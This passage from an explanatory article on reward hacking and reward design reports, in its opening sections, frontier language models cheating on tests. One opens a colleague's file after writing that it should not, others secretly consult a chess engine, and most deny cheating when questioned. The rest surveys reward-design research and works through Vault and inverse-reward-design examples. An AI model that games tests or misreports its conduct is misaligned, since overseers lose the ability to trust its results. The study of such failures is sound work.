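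Some of the records support this. In a *CheatBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it wrote that using a colleague's submission would misrepresent those abilities and that it should not look. In the next step, it opened the colleague's file. The Decoder describes similar behaviour in AISI's tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when AISI asked them.

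Phan and colleagues also tested whether a reminder helps. They added one of two sentences to the instructions, telling the model either to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or simply not to cheat. The table gives average scores across the ten categories, rounded to whole percentages.

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
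| None | 75% | 37% | 46% | 47% |
| "Own work" | 80% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| "Don't cheat" | 59% | 17% | 13% | 3% |

The objection is right that a designer can correct some language models just by telling them what is wanted, whereas no reminder could have taught the agents in Flower to wait. But the size of the effect that instructions have also suggests that some of the cheating came from doubt about the rules. In a chess test, models could secretly consult a strong chess program. GPT-6 Astra consulted it in 90% of games when the instructions said that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess algorithms, and in 15% when they mentioned "other players" instead. No model can beat the best chess programs by its own play, so the first wording may have left it unclear what kind of play the testers expected.

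Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to excuse, since it still cheated in most cases after being plainly told not to. Models that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated more often, in 74.6% of cases compared with 62.3% for the rest.

However, a model's written reasoning does not prove that it weighed up the rule and decided to break it. The models in Schmied and colleagues' study often reasoned correctly about which button to press and then pressed another, in a task where cheating was impossible. A model can therefore act differently from what it writes without being dishonest.

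The cause may also be much the same as in the older agents. If exploiting a test earned reward in training, the model becomes more likely to do it again, even if it can explain why it shouldn't. The comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning fits this explanation. Unlike game-trained agents, language models can know the intention, but this changes their behaviour only if training has also made them act on it.

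Instructions work best when they name the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly what not to do in each setting, such as recording invalid sales or writing a program around a faulty test. This brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but had much less effect in two of the programming settings. They expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance which exploits to name.

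## How designers find and correct a bad point scheme

A designer can sometimes correct a language model by telling it which exploit to avoid, but an agent that learns only from points needs a different point scheme. Designers usually look for one by changing a few numbers, training the agent again and watching what it does. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

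### What thirty experts did with four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field design a reward for a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. One corner of a walled grid has food and another has water. Eating relieves hunger for one move, but the player can eat only when not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each move and lasts until the player drinks. The player has 200 moves and aims to be hungry for as few of them as possible.

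Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added something else.

The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and measured how well that policy kept the player fed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

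One participant chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. When the researchers checked this reward, it worked if the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed if they were in opposite ones. A rough calculation shows why the distance matters. Suppose thirst always returns ten moves after a drink, and ignore the move spent drinking. If the food is three moves from the water, the player walks for three moves, eats for seven and walks back hungry and thirsty for three. That earns 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 8.35 points in 13 moves, or about 0.64 per move. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.5 per move, so eating is better. If the food is nine moves away, the round trip allows only one move of eating and earns about 0.27 per move, so the best policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

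Most participants (83%) set their rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty is a reasonable second best, but the player can stay in that condition for the whole game.

The study also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another, which the researchers call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The ranking with γ at 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Some of this may be noise, since they trained only ten agents per reward and setting, but the most extreme differences remained in many more runs. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN stayed fed for about 139,000 of a million moves, but those trained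 with A2C stayed fed for only about 15,000.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for neighbouring corners, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. This does no harm if the designer never changes the algorithm, but when other researchers use the reward to compare algorithms, the comparison favours the one the designer used. Booth and colleagues therefore advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a training setting.

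### When the best training reward is not the objective

A well-known textbook gives simpler advice, which is to reward what you want achieved and not how you want it achieved. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this can be the wrong way to train a limited agent. Their argument has four premises:

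1. The designer judges behaviour by some objective, such as the number of moves spent fed.
2. The agent is limited. It may plan only a few moves ahead, see only part of the game or have little time to learn, so training on the objective does not bring out the best possible behaviour.
3. Some other reward leads this limited agent to behaviour that does better by the objective.
4. The designer can find such a reward by trying many and measuring each one by the objective.

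If all four hold, the designer should train the agent on something other than the objective. The objective is one of the candidates, so the best candidate can never do worse than the objective. Whether another candidate does better depends on the agent and the game.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the original version of Hungry-Thirsty with 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, although thirst does not count in the objective. Every function that outperformed the best of those ignoring thirst included a penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst did not eat often enough.

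Sorg and colleagues built a game in which a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can see a worm only when standing on it. The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
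| Reward for worms only | 0.009 |
| Best mix of worms and bonus | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has already looked | 115.3 |

The agent rewarded only for worms did far worse than one that moved at random. In a version where the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead, the bonus helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was always enough to reach the worm.

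The textbook advice is therefore sound for the objective but not always for the training reward. A reward that suits a limited agent can also become a bad one when the agent improves. The best mix in the table gave 0.147 for a worm and up to 0.989 per move for variety. The bonus is 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of moves since the bird last took that action in that place. A bird that repeats a circuit every ten moves gets about 0.89 per move, while one that repeats itself only every thirty moves gets about 0.96. Over ten moves the difference is about 0.66, more than four worms' worth. A bird that could plan for this bonus perfectly would often pass up a worm for the sake of variety. (Potential-based bonuses avoid this danger, because they leave the best policy unchanged.)

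The fourth premise is also demanding. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation", meaning they show only that helpful rewards exist. The designer must still search for one, using an objective they can measure. The argument doesn't help a designer whose objective is wrong.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the opposite worry, that the designer has left something out. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and asks which intentions could have led someone to write it. It works in four steps:

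1. The agent works out what the written reward would make it do in the situations the designer had in mind.
2. For each possible intention, it calculates how good that behaviour would be.
3. It considers an intention more likely if the behaviour does well by it, compared with what other written rewards would have produced.
4. In a new situation, it picks the plan with the best worst case among the intentions that remain plausible.

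The third step assumes that the probability of someone writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The designer tests it on a map where it can cross either four squares of dirt or two of grass. The dirt route scores 6 and the grass route 4, so the robot takes the dirt. The map has no lava, and the designer's scheme has no penalty for crossing it.

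The designer may have any of four intentions, because grass may really be worth −3 or −1, and lava 0 or −20. Before seeing the written reward, the robot gives lava at −20 a probability of 10% and treats the two values for grass as equally likely. In this example, β is 1 and the designer could have written only a reward that leads to the dirt route or one that leads to the grass route. If grass is really −3, the designer picks the one that leads to the dirt route with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 88%. If grass is really −1, the grass route returns 8, and that probability falls to 12%.

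| Possible intention | Probability before | True return by dirt | True return by grass | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava 0 | 45% | 6 | 4 | 79% |
| Grass −3, lava −20 | 5% | 6 | 4 | 9% |
| Grass −1, lava 0 | 45% | 6 | 8 | 11% |
| Grass −1, lava −20 | 5% | 6 | 8 | 1% |

The robot has learned that grass is probably bad, but it has learned nothing about lava because no value for lava would have changed anything on the test map. It still assigns a 10% chance to lava being worth −20.

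On a new map, the robot can cross six squares of dirt or two of lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally scores the dirt route at 4 and the lava route at 10, so it crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the four intentions scores the lava route at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, which is still more than 4, so it crosses the lava too. Only a robot that judges each route by its worst case takes the dirt, because the lava route could score −30.

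In experiments on larger grids of this kind, robots using the method entered lava far less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, though less well if the written reward relied on a program that classified every square as one of the familiar terrains.

The method corrects omissions that matter only in new situations. It works only if the designer wrote a reward that succeeds in familiar situations and the agent knows which situations those were. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent that believes the designer checked every layout will wrongly conclude from the reward that standing at distant water is good. It has no reason to conclude this if it knows that the designer was thinking of neighbouring corners. The method also wouldn't stop the agent in SisterSaviour from killing hostages when killing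 one earns 6 points, because the hostages are there from the beginning and so aren't a new situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The robot must also start with a list of what the designer might have intended that includes something close to the right answer.

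### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. In Eureka, the best-known system, GPT-4 wrote a reward as program code, an agent trained on it in a simulator, and GPT-4 revised the code after seeing the results. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts on 83% of 29 tasks but needed many full training runs.

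Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, improved on this by keeping the five best rewards found so far and giving the language model three jobs: trying new ideas, making careful repairs and combining good rewards. On six robot tasks, their rewards averaged 2.49 and Eureka's averaged 1.46, on a scale where the benchmark designers' own rewards score 1 and a reward for success alone scores 0. Much of the 2.49 average comes from one task, in which a robot arm works on a cabinet. The human reward had a raw score of 0.12 on that task, while the new one had a perfect 1.00, which counts as 8.1 on the scale. The average over the other five tasks is about 1.36, still clearly better than the human rewards.

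These systems correct a poor training reward, as in Sorg and colleagues' argument, but they assume that the designer can already measure success. Chang and colleagues choose among rewards using a separate measure for each task, such as forward speed. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka's feedback also implicitly depends on an existing measure. If that measure is flawed, like the score in *CoastRunners*, a better search will find a reward that more effectively trains the agent to circle in the lagoon.

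Newer systems change what the language model can see and decide. Eureka gives it the average, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward, whereas the system in *RDA* (2026) also looks at images of what the agent did. Images could help reveal failures that the scores don't show, such as a boat that scores well while on fire. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka in which GPT-6 Astra builds the test of success itself and compares the candidates without a fixed rule. The designer no longer has to supply the test, but someone still has to check that it measures what the designer wants.

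*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looked at what goes wrong when a model writes a reward in one attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often gave so many bonuses that the agent could score well without finishing the task, or misread the information the game provided. In KeyCorridor, a game about finding a key and getting through a corridor, agents trained on its first attempts succeeded 31.2% of the time. The rate rose to 86.7% after the researchers ran short training tests and gave the model the results and a list of common mistakes. In a game with a gap in a wall of lava, however, agents did best with no extra reward, succeeding 64.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% using the first attempts and 54.4% after revision.

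Much of the improvement may have come from the list of mistakes rather than the test results. When the researchers gave that list to three models from the start, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, none of the six comparisons showed a clear benefit from revision after they corrected for multiple testing.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that an agent should give less weight to rewards it has reason to doubt. The discount here has nothing to do with delay or γ. The agent keeps five separate estimates of how good each action is and also receives reward ratings from three annotators. It then scores the action as

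average estimate / (1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ)),

where σₘ measures how much the five estimates disagree, σₕ measures how much the annotators disagree, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

In the smallest test, a robot on a six-by-six grid earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 4 for entering a trap it was supposed to avoid. An ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode, and the new agent almost never did. On a larger grid with three traps, visits fell by 93.6%.

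These results are weaker evidence than they look. The annotators were simulated, and Singha made one of them five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement showed the agent where the traps were. The paper also reports an average true return of −4.0 on the small grid, which is exactly what a robot gets if it makes 40 moves at −0.1 each and never reaches the goal. A robot that does nothing useful can easily avoid traps. However, the return the agent observed was 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal, and the paper does not explain the difference.

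The method can correct errors in a reward where people or estimates disagree. It assumes that errors and disagreement occur together. If every annotator agrees that hitting targets is good, the boat in the lagoon gets full credit for each target it hits.

### Checking a small scheme by hand

The designer still has some checking to do with all these methods, but for a small game, much of it can happen before training. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* treats shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting as separate sources of misalignment, so it makes sense to check for each.

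This example again uses Vault, with the same 200 moves and points: 2 for each of the ten coins, 5 for the hostage, and 8 back from the banker for every 3 handed over. The player starts next to the banker, who pays out wherever the player is and then accepts money again. The coins lie around the banker, so the player can pick up one every second move during the first twenty-move wait. The hostage is ten moves away, and the designer has set γ to 0.99.

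The first step is to list the plays that might score best, along with the one the designer wants.

| Play | Score | Return at γ = 0.99 | Hostage free on move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the hostage | 5 | 4.57 | 10 |
| Collect the coins, then free the hostage | 25 | 21.85 | 30 |
| Invest once, collect the coins, then free the hostage | 30 | 25.40 | 30 |
| Collect the coins, invest nine times, then free the hostage | 70 | 35.20 | 182 |
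| Collect the coins, invest nine times, leave the hostage | 65 | 34.39 | Never |

The designer should rank the plays by preference before looking at the returns, then compare the ranking with the returns. A designer who wants the hostage out quickly would rank the last play at the bottom, but it has the second-highest return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the measure is unreliable if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

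The next step is to check the exchange rates that the points imply. Here a hostage is worth the same as two and a half coins or one investment with the banker, a rate few designers would choose on purpose.

Designers then look for anything the agent can collect more than once. The coins disappear when collected and rescuing the hostage ends the game, but the banker can pay out nine times, for a total profit of 45 points, so the best-scoring play delays the rescue until move 182.

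Designers also have to compare the delays with the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.99, the agent should keep investing, but by move 182 the hostage adds only 0.81 to a return of about 35, so an agent could easily miss the rescue and lose little. At γ = 0.95, the banker is no longer worth using, and the best play frees the hostage on move 30. A designer who tested the scheme only at 0.95 would not notice the problem.

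The simplest repair is to let the banker deal only once, so that the best play is to invest once, collect the coins and free the hostage. If even one investment delays the rescue too long, the designer has to remove the coins or make them worth much less. The designer should repeat the check after any change to the game, not just to the points, because a shorter time limit alone can make leaving the hostage behind score higher.

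Finally, the designer should record whether and when the hostage gets out, separately from the reward, and compare the trained agent's return with the return of the desired play. This also works in games with too many plays to list, as long as someone can demonstrate or program a good one. Suppose the desired play is the one that invests once, which returns 25.40. With the repaired scheme, an agent that takes the coins and the banker's profit but leaves the hostage gets 21.66, so it has missed a better play and needs more exploration or training. With the original scheme, an agent that leaves the hostage can get 34.39. Further training would at best teach it to free the hostage on move 182, so the designer has to change the points.
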